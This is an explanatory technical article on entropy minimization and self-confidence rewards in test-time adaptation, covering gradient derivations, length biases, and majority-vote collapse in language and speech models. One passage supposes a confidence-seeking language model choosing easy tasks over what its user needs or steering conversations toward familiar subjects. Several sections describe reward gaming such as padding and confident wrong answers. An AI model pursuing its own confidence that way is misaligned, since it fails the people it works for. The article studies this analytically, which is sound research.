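# Entropy minimization and self-confidence objectives as hidden rewards in test-time adaptation

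## Test-time adaptation and the question of a hidden reward

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model's parameters while the model is in use, based on the unlabeled inputs it receives. Most machine-learning models are instead trained on examples with known answers, then frozen and deployed. A frozen model tends to lose accuracy when its inputs differ from the training data, for example when images come from a different camera or another hospital's scanner. Test-time adaptation is meant to recover some of that accuracy.

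According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), work on the idea grew quickly from around 2020, beginning with image classifiers. One of the two papers it credits with starting this work, *TENT* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), adapts a classifier by making its predictions more confident. In 2025 several groups applied the idea to language models, rewarding them for confidence or for agreement among their own answers. All of these objectives are label-free in the sense that they use only the model's outputs, not correct answers.

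Test-time adaptation methods are meant to improve accuracy, but accuracy can't be measured without labels. Confidence and agreement can, so training increases those. Confidence may therefore work as a hidden reward, a quantity that training increases even though it was introduced as a loss or as a stand-in for accuracy. Whether it does depends a good deal on what one means by the claim.

### Entropy, and why it needs no labels

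For each input, a classifier outputs a probability for every possible answer. These probabilities add up to 1 and are called its output distribution. Given a blurred photograph, a classifier with three classes might assign 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to fox. A language model produces a distribution over its vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words) for every token it writes, so a response of 500 tokens involves 500 output distributions.

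Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the photograph, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80 nats. If the classifier had given probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be about 0.11 nats. An even three-way split has an entropy of 1.10 nats.

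This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a computer can work out how each parameter affects the entropy and adjust the parameters to lower it on any input, a procedure called entropy minimization. Moving from the first distribution to the second lowers the entropy by 0.69 nats whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. If it shows a cat, the usual supervised loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, falls from 0.36 to 0.02. If it shows a dog, the probability of the right answer drops from 0.2 to 0.01, and the loss rises from 1.6 to 4.6.

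Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. To avoid this, they adapt on batches of images with shared parameters, so that each adjustment has to serve many images at once. This makes a trivial solution harder to reach but still possible, since a classifier that labels every image "cat" with full certainty also has zero entropy.

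### The assumption behind it

The idea that lower entropy should bring more right answers comes from semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have labels and many do not. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio noted that a classifier that models only the probability of labels given inputs learns nothing from unlabeled examples, unless one assumes some relation between where the inputs lie and what their labels are. They assumed that classes overlap little. If most inputs clearly belong to one class, a good classifier should be confident about most inputs, and the boundary between classes should run through regions where few inputs fall.

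Their training criterion adds that assumption to the ordinary one. The learner maximizes

(log-likelihood of the known labels) − λ × (entropy of the predictions on unlabeled examples)

where the weight λ sets how much the assumption counts. In their first experiments the two classes were bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions, with between 50 and 200 labeled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabeled ones. Averaged over 75 such set-ups, the entropy term cut the error rate from 14.9% to 14.1%. Knowing all the labels would have brought it to 10.4%. So the gain was real but modest, and unlabeled examples helped most where the classes were well separated.

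They then deliberately broke the assumption by drawing the true class boundary through the middle of each cluster, so that the clusters carried no information about the labels. The method still did about as well as training on the labeled examples alone, because cross-validation, a check against held-out labeled examples, had set λ close to zero.

That safeguard needs labels, which are not available at test time. Wang and colleagues describe their contribution as using entropy "as the sole loss", so there is no supervised term to counteract it and no held-out labels to show when its weight should be reduced. The method therefore depends entirely on the assumption. They did find support for it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. They also found that heavier corruption goes with higher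 entropy.

Later surveys keep the assumption but add warnings. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that entropy objectives require the model's confidence to still be reasonably trustworthy on the new inputs, and that these objectives can reinforce confident mistakes under severe shifts. For language models, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that the model must already place useful probability on good solutions and that its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand.

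A correlation like this describes a model at one moment. Training on confidence changes the model, and nothing in the objective preserves the correlation. Much of the experimental dispute is about how long it lasts.

### What counts as test-time adaptation

How far any such push can go depends on whether the model keeps its effects. Episodic adaptation restores the original parameters after each input or other bounded unit of work. Continual adaptation keeps the updated parameters, so each update starts where the last one ended. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) distinguishes the two by whether predictions on one batch of inputs are independent of earlier batches. This choice is separate from the choice of loss. As Niu and colleagues note, the same Tent update can be run with or without resets.

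Some methods fall between resetting after every input and never resetting. *RDumb* (2023) proposes continual adaptation with a return to the initial weights at fixed intervals, which limits how much damage can accumulate. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that a fixed schedule can reset at a poor moment and discard useful learning, so it makes the timing and extent of the reset adaptive. Resets matter a lot to the question of a hidden reward, because a bias toward confidence lasts only a few updates if the weights are reset after every input but can build up for as long as the system runs if they never are.

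Test-time adaptation resembles several other methods. Domain adaptation uses unlabeled examples from the new setting during training, while domain generalization uses none, relying on the original training to be broad enough. In source-free domain adaptation, engineers collect the entire new dataset and adapt the model to it before making any predictions. Xiao and Snoek treat source-free domain adaptation as a separate problem, but Liang and colleagues count it as test-time adaptation.

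For language models, the most important distinction is between test-time adaptation and ordinary training on unlabeled data. Niu and colleagues call something test-time learning when the running system changes its own state and uses the changed state within the same deployment. If engineers instead save the inputs for a later, separate round of training, it counts as ordinary training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes adapting to test data from training on outside unlabeled data.

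By this standard, several well-known methods count as training. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports reinforcement learning on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the model's own confidence as the reward. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) trains a pretrained model on unlabeled questions to give answers that agree in meaning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents three methods. Two train the model on its own unlabeled outputs. The third adjusts the output probabilities during use and changes no parameters, so the model learns nothing from it.

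Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, train on a benchmark's questions without the answers and then score the model on those same questions. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, do the same on four of their five benchmarks. For the fifth, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they keep separate training and test questions. Training on the test questions is still very different from running a live system that learns as queries arrive. Zuo and colleagues train for up to 80 episodes on a single benchmark before the final scoring, which resembles adaptation to a whole collected dataset.

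Results from ordinary training are still relevant to the question because the objectives are the same. They are less informative about how fast a deployed system would drift, since the data, run length and stopping point all differ.

### Reward, policy gradient, pseudo-label, calibration

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores an output, and training changes the model's parameters to increase the expected reward. The reward usually comes from outside the model, although the method does not require an external source. For example, a correct answer to a mathematics problem might be scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

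A policy gradient is the standard way to raise a model's expected reward. The model samples outputs, a program scores them, and the update makes each sampled output more probable in proportion to its score. The program usually subtracts the average score first, so outputs that score below average become less probable.

A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, treated as the correct answer. Training on pseudo-labels is older than test-time adaptation, and Grandvalet and Bengio showed that a version of it is a special case of their criterion, with λ = 1. Majority-vote training uses a pseudo-label to assign rewards. It treats the most common answer among many samples as correct and gives each sample that matches it a reward of 1.

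A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. Entropy minimization is founded on a weaker assumption, that confident answers are right more often than less confident ones. A model that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.99 and 40% of the time when it is 0.9 satisfies this assumption but is badly overconfident. Accuracy can therefore improve while calibration gets worse.

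### Three readings of "hidden reward"

On the first, formal reading, calling confidence a hidden reward means that the gradient of the label-free loss equals the gradient of some reward, which can be checked mathematically. A weak version of this claim is trivially true, since minimizing any loss is the same as maximizing its negative, and this holds for supervised training on correct labels too. A more useful version names a particular reward and shows that the loss produces the same update as a policy gradient on it. Much of the 2025 work on language models states its reward explicitly. Prabhudesai and colleagues, for example, use negative entropy as their reward, so only the gap between that reward and accuracy could be hidden.

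The behavioral reading predicts that training favors confident or uniform outputs whether or not they are right. Researchers can test this by tracking the objective and accuracy during training and looking for the point where they diverge. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found such a point when they trained a small language model on its own majority votes. The model at first kept pace with one trained on true answers, but later its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how this can happen on a single question. A wrong answer that happens to be popular is rewarded, so its share of the votes grows from round to round. Agreement alone does not reveal the error, because a wrong majority can be as decisive as a right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026),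 in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that such errors generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

On the dispositional reading, the trained model has learned to pursue confidence, or some other goal, across situations, including ones unlike its training. A language model with such a goal might choose an easy task over the one its user needs done, or steer a conversation toward subjects it is certain about. An ordinary image classifier could not behave this way, because it cannot choose which images it receives.

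Each of these readings needs its own evidence. A gradient identity gives the direction of a single step but does not establish where many steps lead. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together during training on two sets of mathematics problems. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), the useful gains arrive within about ten steps, and lowering the same loss much further may harm reasoning. The identity holds both before and after that point, so it is not enough to predict any such harm.

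Inferring a disposition from behavior takes even more evidence. A classifier that has collapsed into answering "cat" to every input is a very strong case of the behavioral reading, yet it pursues nothing. The reward acted on its parameters during training, and the finished network need not contain anything that represents entropy, let alone seeks to lower it. Similarly, when a language model has become terse or repetitive under a confidence reward, the habit can look the same from outside whether or not the model has a goal. To support the dispositional reading, an experimenter would have to switch the adaptation off, put the model in an unfamiliar setting where it has real choices, and find that it gives up something else in order to be certain.

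## How an entropy loss becomes a reward

### A single prediction

For a single prediction, a few lines of calculus settle the formal reading. Wang and colleagues minimize the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k. Changing the parameters changes each product pₖ log pₖ in two ways, through pₖ and through log pₖ. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the product rule gives

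−∇H = Σ (log pₖ) ∇pₖ + Σ pₖ ∇log pₖ

The second sum is zero. Each term pₖ ∇log pₖ is just ∇pₖ, and because the probabilities always add up to 1, their changes cancel out. Writing pₖ ∇log pₖ for ∇pₖ in the first sum then leaves

−∇H = Σ pₖ × (log pₖ) × ∇log pₖ

This is the average policy gradient for a model that draws class k with probability pₖ and receives a reward of log pₖ. The update treats the reward as a constant, as if it came from outside the model. So for a single prediction, entropy minimization is reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward. For the blurred photograph, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are −0.36 for cat, −1.61 for dog and −2.30 for fox. Tent computes the whole sum instead of drawing a class, since a classifier has few enough classes to do so.

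The strength of the push on each class is also easy to work out. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written zₖ, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives how the entropy responds to each logit:

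∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ (log pₖ + H)

Since the average reward is −H, the bracket is the reward for class k minus the average reward. For the photograph, H is 0.80, so the gradient on the cat logit is −0.7 × (−0.36 + 0.80), or about −0.31. The gradients on the dog and fox logits are about +0.16 and +0.15. Training moves against the gradient, which raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. If the animal is a dog, supervised training would instead raise the dog logit, with a gradient of −0.8.

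A class gains whenever its probability is above e^(−H), which is about 0.45 here. Two classes can exceed the threshold at once. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.39 and the two leading classes gain equally, whereas with a pseudo-label only one of them would gain.

The gradient is zero at both extremes. When all classes are equally likely, log pₖ equals −H for each of them, so every bracket is zero. When one class has all the probability, its log-probability and the entropy are both zero, and the other classes have zero probability, so their gradients are zero too. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the gradient on the cat logit is already only −0.09. The loss therefore barely reinforces a confident mistake any further, but it doesn't correct it either.

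*Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) treats this fading as a flaw, because adaptation stalls once most predictions are confident. One of its replacements, the hard likelihood ratio loss, uses the log-odds of the top class, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its log-probability, so the gradient stays the same size at any level of confidence. But this loss has no lower limit, which means the corresponding reward has no upper limit, whereas a log-probability reward can't rise above zero. The model therefore has to be designed to keep the logits from growing without bound. Niu and colleagues add that such objectives still depend on how reliable the chosen measure of confidence is.

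Training on correct answers can also lower entropy, so falling entropy doesn't prove that a model is being rewarded for confidence. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* shows that, to a first approximation, rewarding a token lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. In the paper's training runs, this approximation had the same sign as the full expression for an average of 91.7% of sampled updates. A model rewarded mostly for answers it already favored will therefore grow more confident, even if every reward comes from a true answer key.

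### Models that write token by token

The probability π(y) of a language model's response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The entropy is now a sum over all possible responses, which are far too many to list, so programs estimate it from samples.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, compare two estimates. The sequence estimate is −log π(y) for a sampled response. The token estimate adds up the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at every step of that response. Both equal the true entropy on average, as long as the true entropy is finite. Writing Ĥ(y) for either estimate and E for the average over responses that the model samples, the gradient is

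∇H = E[Ĥ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

The first term is a policy gradient with Ĥ(y) as a penalty, so minimizing it makes high-entropy responses less probable. The second, a direct entropy term, holds the sampled response fixed and lowers the entropy estimate along it. Both terms are necessary because the parameters determine which responses the model writes and how uncertain it is along each one.

With the sequence estimate, the direct term averages to zero for the same reason as in the single prediction, leaving only the policy-gradient term. With the token estimate, both terms generally contribute to the gradient. The exception is a single prediction, where the token estimate is H whichever class the model draws, so the policy-gradient term is zero and the direct term is the whole gradient.

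By this accounting, several published methods follow only part of the entropy gradient. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* keeps only the direct term, as does EM-FT, the fine-tuning method of Agarwal and colleagues. Their EM-RL-token, which uses the negative sum of token entropies as its reward, keeps only the policy-gradient term. Their EM-RL-sequence uses log π(y) as its reward and follows the complete gradient. Agarwal and colleagues presented their methods as different ways of optimizing the same quantity, and reported gains in reasoning from both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A partial gradient can evidently be useful, but its side effects may differ from those of the full gradient.

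A programmer can also lose the effect altogether by entering −log π(y) as a loss and letting the software differentiate it on sampled responses, because the resulting gradient is zero on average. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found this mistake in work on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Developers often penalize this divergence to keep a language model close to its starting point. The same mathematics applies to entropy, because a distribution's divergence from a uniform one is a constant minus its entropy. In their small test, differentiating the simplest sampled estimate of the divergence made the divergence grow, probably because the parameters were drifting at random.

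Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, saw a similar difference when they trained two language models on mathematics problems. Training was stable with that simplest estimate in the reward, but became unstable at several penalty strengths when the same estimate was in the loss. Knowing what a method rewards therefore requires checking both the formula and where it appears in the program.

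### A choice between A and B

A two-token response shows what each term does. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. The second token has an entropy of 0.2 nats after A and 1.0 nats after B. Each distribution has its own logits, so changing one distribution doesn't affect the others. The total entropy is 1.29 nats, with 0.69 from the first token and an average of 0.6 from the second.

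The direct term sharpens the distribution after A and the one after B. It leaves the choice between A and B alone, because the gradient vanishes at an even split. The policy-gradient term, by contrast, favors A, since responses that begin with A carry 0.8 nats less entropy. Its gradient on the logit for A is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −0.2

and the gradient for B is +0.2. One step of size 1 would raise the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.60 and lower the total entropy to about 1.19 nats. The model would be no surer than before about what follows A or what follows B. It would simply arrive more often at the place where it is sure.

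The two terms can also have opposite signs. Suppose B starts with probability 0.6. The direct term now raises the probability of B, with a gradient of +0.10 on the logit for A, but the policy-gradient term contributes −0.19. The exact gradient therefore raises the probability of A, the less likely opening. Sharpening moves probability toward outputs that are already more likely, so at the first token this update does the opposite of sharpening.

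So only the policy-gradient term rewards the model for steering toward situations where it will be confident. In an essay, A might be a stock opening that nearly determines the next sentence, and B a specific claim that could lead in many directions. A method that keeps only the direct term does not reward choosing A for the low entropy that follows. Because a real network shares parameters across predictions, such a method might still shift the choice between A and B, but the shift would not depend on which opening leads to lower entropy.

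The incentive also covers only the sampled response. A user's reply adds nothing to Ĥ(y), so the model gets no reward for making that reply predictable unless the training samples span whole conversations.

### What the different rewards pay for

Work on language models uses majority voting and several measures of confidence. The table lists the versions that He and colleagues compare. T is the number of tokens in the response, πₜ is the next-token distribution at step t, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

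| Reward | Formula | What it pays for | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ) | Very low probabilities for unlikely tokens | Averaged, so extra tokens help if they score above the average |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(πₜ) | Steps with one clear continuation | Averaged, so easy or repeated tokens help |
| Trajectory log-probability | (1/T) log π(y) | Tokens that the model finds likely | Averaged, so easy or repeated tokens help |
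| Sequence probability | π(y) | Whole responses that the model finds likely | Extra tokens almost always lower it, so short responses win |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Agreement on the final answer | No direct effect |

Length has a large effect on sequence probability. A ten-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.5 is about 37 times more probable than a 100-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.9, even though the model is far more confident in each token of the longer one.

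Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding with low-entropy tokens. Suppose a 100-token response has 0.2 nats of entropy per token, and the model then adds 100 tokens of repetition at 0.01 nats each. The summed entropy rises from 20 to 21 nats, so a reward based on the sum gets slightly worse. The average falls from 0.2 to about 0.1 nats, so a reward based on the average improves by nearly half. Agarwal and colleagues defined their two rewards as sums, but *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the trajectory reward by length, which changes which responses score well. He and colleagues trace both overly short answers and repetitive padding to these formulas.

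Dividing by length also breaks the exact identity with entropy. The leftover term in the derivation averages to zero only if every response has the same weight. Dividing by length gives short responses more weight, which leaves the gradient of the average of 1/T. This correction is small for responses of several hundred tokens, but a policy gradient on the averaged log-probability is no longer strictly the gradient of an entropy.

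Entropy and self-certainty can differ on which of two predictions is more confident. Self-certainty averages the log-probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, so it is very sensitive to how small the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39 nats and a self-certainty of 0.93. An almost even split between two tokens, with 0.001 left for the third, has a higher entropy of 0.70, which indicates less confidence, but also a higher self-certainty of 1.67, which indicates more.

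Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call self-certainty, token-level entropy and trajectory log-probability partially equivalent, since training on any of them reduces the entropy of the model's outputs. Their proof for self-certainty differentiates the reward itself, as one would with a loss, but a policy gradient treats the reward as a fixed number. At a single step, self-certainty is the same whichever token the model draws, so a policy gradient would leave that step's distribution unchanged. The proof is therefore sound for optimizing self-certainty directly, but it doesn't cover the update that reinforcement learning normally makes. The claim that training on self-certainty lowers entropy in practice rests more on experiments than on this proof.

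He and colleagues write most of these rewards as versions of one formula, a cross-entropy between the model's distribution and some reference distribution. They note that a more probable response does not always have higher self-certainty. The same should be true of token-level entropy. In the A-or-B example, B can be the more likely opening and still get the lower reward.

Sequence probability and voting have identities similar to the one for entropy. If the reward for drawing answer k is pₖ instead of log pₖ, the average policy gradient is Σ pₖ ∇pₖ, which is half the gradient of Σ pₖ², the chance that two independent draws agree. Using sequence probability as the reward therefore favors producing the same response twice, word for word. Agarwal and colleagues use a soft vote as a baseline, in which the reward is the share of samples with the same final answer. With many samples, this favors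 two responses reaching the same answer, even if their reasoning differs.

A hard majority vote rewards only the most common answer. If the answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model draws enough samples to identify the most common one reliably, the vote pushes their logits by +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. Entropy minimization would push them by +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15. Both methods raise the first answer and lower the other two here, but voting acts only on final answers, so a hesitant derivation and a fluent one get the same reward if they end in the same number.

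### Tests on speech recognition

Huang and colleagues tested their decomposition on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which writes transcriptions token by token. Their 23 test conditions included ten kinds of background noise, six foreign accents in English and seven languages other than English. For each recording, the program sampled 16 transcriptions, updated the model's normalization layers, and repeated this ten times before producing the final transcription. It then restored the original parameters. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

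| Method | Noise | Accents | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.53% | 19.35% | 24.58% |
| Direct term on one transcription | 21.91% | 18.77% | 24.08% |
| Sequence estimate, complete gradient | 21.34% | 17.68% | 24.17% |
| Token estimate, both terms | 20.77% | 17.05% | 24.07% |
| Both terms, with beam search | 19.15% | 16.21% | 22.63% |

The complete token gradient clearly outperformed the direct term on noise and accents, but only barely on other languages. On Spanish-accented English, the direct term alone raised the error from 18.31% to 19.47%, while the two terms together lowered it to 17.57%.

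This comparison isn't quite fair to the direct term, which had one transcription to learn from instead of 16. A second experiment gave each version the same number of samples in three of the conditions. With 4, 16 or 64 samples, the policy-gradient term alone consistently beat the direct term alone, and the two together were generally best. With a single sample, the policy gradient was unstable and the direct term won. The direct term did about equally well at every sample size, so extra samples don't explain the policy gradient's advantage. Much of the benefit seems to come from changing which transcriptions the model produces.

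The last row of the table needs more caution because beam search can improve results without any training. It keeps several of the most probable partial transcriptions instead of sampling at random. Huang and colleagues report plain beam search for six conditions. In four of them, it made fewer errors than adaptation with random samples and both terms. In Polish, it also beat adaptation combined with beam search, with an error rate of 22.08% against 23.20%. Searching harder for a probable transcription can therefore achieve some of what adaptation does, without changing the model.

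Huang and colleagues give an example relevant to the length problem. Whisper had transcribed a short phrase about the time as a string of numbers ending in an endless run of fives, and adaptation fixed it. Their loss is the summed entropy, so a long loop increases it even if each token is fairly certain. That may be why adaptation removed the repetition, which an entropy objective might otherwise encourage, although they don't test this explanation.

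The direct term can also work well by itself. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it alone to adapt Phi-4-Multimodal, a 5.6-billion-parameter model that takes speech and text and outputs text. They restored the parameters after every batch of five recordings and skipped tokens whose top probability was below a threshold. On speech with added noise, five steps reduced the word error rate from 5.83% to 4.99%. Training on pseudo-labels instead, without the filter, reduced it only to 5.56%.

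Without the filter, entropy minimization cut the error to 5.23% after three steps, but it rose again to 5.49% after five. In a harder test with echoes, the unfiltered version did best, cutting a 32.73% error rate by 6.41 percentage points. It also did best on translation and on questions about audio, though it raised accuracy on the audio questions by only 0.69 percentage points. The best threshold therefore depended on the task, and Wu and colleagues could identify it only because they had the correct transcriptions.

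Neither set of experiments provides much evidence about harmful steering, since a recording leaves the model little freedom over what to write. A transcription that is easy to continue is often a sensible sentence, which is often what the speaker said. In one example, adaptation correctly changed "a fleet and agent" to "an athlete and a giant". An open-ended request allows many more continuations that are predictable for reasons unrelated to correctness, so the same policy-gradient term could behave quite differently.

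### What an identity of gradients leaves open

Entropy minimization is exactly equivalent to training on a log-probability reward, but ordinary supervised training can also be written as training on a reward. Suppose the correct class has probability p, and the model receives a reward of 1/p for drawing it and zero for any other class. The average policy gradient is then ∇log p, which is the supervised update. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph of a dog, the reward for answering "dog" is 5. Few people would conclude from this that a classifier trained on labels wants to collect such rewards, and the equivalence is no better evidence that a classifier trained to minimize entropy does.

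In supervised training, a label determines which answer earns the reward, whereas entropy minimization bases the reward on the model's own probabilities, which change with every update. The decomposition also implies that methods with the policy-gradient term should drift toward openings that make the rest of the response predictable, more so than methods with only the direct term. The Whisper experiments are consistent with this, but they measured word errors, not the choice of openings.

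The identity also doesn't determine how a real network responds to the gradient. The calculations for A and B gave every choice its own logits, but in a network, an update that raises the cat logit for one photograph also changes the predictions for others, by amounts that depend on what the network has learned. If the photograph shows a dog, the same gradient on the same three logits could make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs in general, or it could mostly correct for the blur and help with all of them.

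## Mathematical models of where the training leads

Predicting the result of thousands of training steps requires knowing how each step changes the reward used in the next. The simplest models describe how repeated majority voting changes the probabilities of a few candidate answers to a single problem.

### One problem and many votes

He and colleagues begin with a reward and a KL penalty. Training maximizes

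(expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. For a fixed reward r, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a majority vote, if the responses that end in the most common answer have a combined probability of p before an exact step, they have

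p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

after it. In other words, the step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).

If p = 0.4 and β = 1, the odds of the majority answer start at 0.67 and grow by a factor of 2.72 per step, so its probability rises to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on this problem rises along the same path. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 0.3, the right answer's probability falls to 0.18, 0.08 and then 0.03. The majority answer grows equally fast in both cases because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

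These steps compound only because He and colleagues make the current model the new reference after each one. If the original model stayed the reference, training would settle at 0.64 for as long as the same answer kept winning. Their experiments used no penalty by default, so β describes an idealized process more than it describes those runs.

Their theorem states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, with the remaining error shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. The final model gives only the initial majority answer, and the responses leading to it keep their original relative probabilities. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability increases at every step.

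An increase at every step isn't enough for this conclusion. A probability that goes from 0.4 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last, rises forever but never reaches 0.5. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η_min of the distance to the exact solution. That does give geometric convergence, but near the limit the guaranteed factor is only

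1 − η_min × (1 − e^(−1/β))

which equals e^(−1/β) only when η_min is 1, meaning that every step is exact. With β = 1, exact steps eventually leave 37% of the remaining error each time, while steps that cover a tenth of the distance leave 94%. Even exact steps take a while to reach the stated rate. In the example above, the first one leaves 59% of the error and the second 47%.

He and colleagues tested the theorem's assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and the winner never changed. These results support the theorem well under those conditions, but their main experiments used eight samples per vote, which makes the winner much less predictable.

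*PowerFlow* (2026) has a separate proof that doesn't assume a stable winner. It uses exact steps and the expected reward, averaged over all possible votes. For any set of samples in which a less likely answer wins, swapping its count with that of the most likely answer gives another possible set, which is more probable unless the two counts are tied. The most likely answer therefore has the best chance of winning, and its lead over every other answer keeps growing until that answer has all the probability. The proof doesn't show how fast this happens or account for random variation between individual votes.

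### When the runner-up wins

Sampling luck can strongly affect which answer training reinforces. For a problem with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues show that the chance of a majority vote over m samples picking the less likely answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the probability of the more likely one. If ρ is 0.6, the bound is about one in a billion for 1,024 samples. For eight samples the bound is 0.85, which is nearly useless, but a direct calculation gives a 29% chance if ties are broken at random. Each time the less likely answer wins, training reinforces it, which makes it more likely to win again.

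In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often the initial runner-up overtakes the leading answer and wins, for multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. When two answers start close together and each has its own logit, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately the probability that a normally distributed random number exceeds the initial gap between the two logits. The spread of that random number grows with the square root of the step size, so smaller steps favor the initial leader. In one of their simulated examples, with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Because a lead of any size tends to widen, most of the uncertainty about which answer will win is gone long before either answer's probability nears 1.

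In a real network, the answers share parameters, so making an unpopular answer less likely can also make one of the two leading answers less likely. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects in three language models before training and used them to simulate the training in advance. Their forecasts of whether the initial leader would win were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, by 0.057 to 0.084 in Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). The forecasts ranked the outcomes well but were not well calibrated. When the simulation ignored the side effects, it fitted the results only if they multiplied the step size by 12 to 40.

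These results qualify the claim that training amplifies whatever the model initially prefers. On 113 of the 500 questions for one model, the initial leader was wrong and the runner-up was right, so an upset would have corrected the error. An upset can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Upsets stop early, however. Hwang and colleagues kept training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 0.95, and the winner didn't change on any of them.

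### Sharpening and what it cannot add

Two years before these papers, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had proposed sharpening as a general account of how a model can improve without outside feedback. By sharpening they mean any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, a score computed from the model alone. Their theory mostly uses the log-probability of a response under the original model. With the penalty included, the exact optimum is then proportional to

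π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where π_base is the original model. If β is 1, this squares each probability and rescales. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

Training ends there because the self-reward and the reference both stay fixed. Entropy minimization instead recomputes its reward from the updated model. If the reference were updated too, a second exact step would square the new probabilities and raise the first answer's probability to 0.99, and further steps would move it toward 1. A developer can therefore choose the amount of sharpening in advance if the self-reward is fixed, but needs some other stopping rule if it updates with the model.

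He et al. sketch an argument that other label-free rewards also lead a model to the answer it initially preferred. The argument holds only if more probable responses earn higher rewards, which self-certainty and token-level entropy don't guarantee. These two rewards may still make a model very certain, but not necessarily of the answer it first preferred.

Sharpening creates no new information, as Audrey Huang and colleagues stress. It can help because a model may contain a good response that it rarely produces. For example, a model might start with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely continuations. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, starts with A and gives a response with probability 0.06. The most likely complete response starts with B and has probability 0.36. Scoring a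 given response is easy, but finding the best-scoring one can be computationally intractable. Training can do some of that search in advance.

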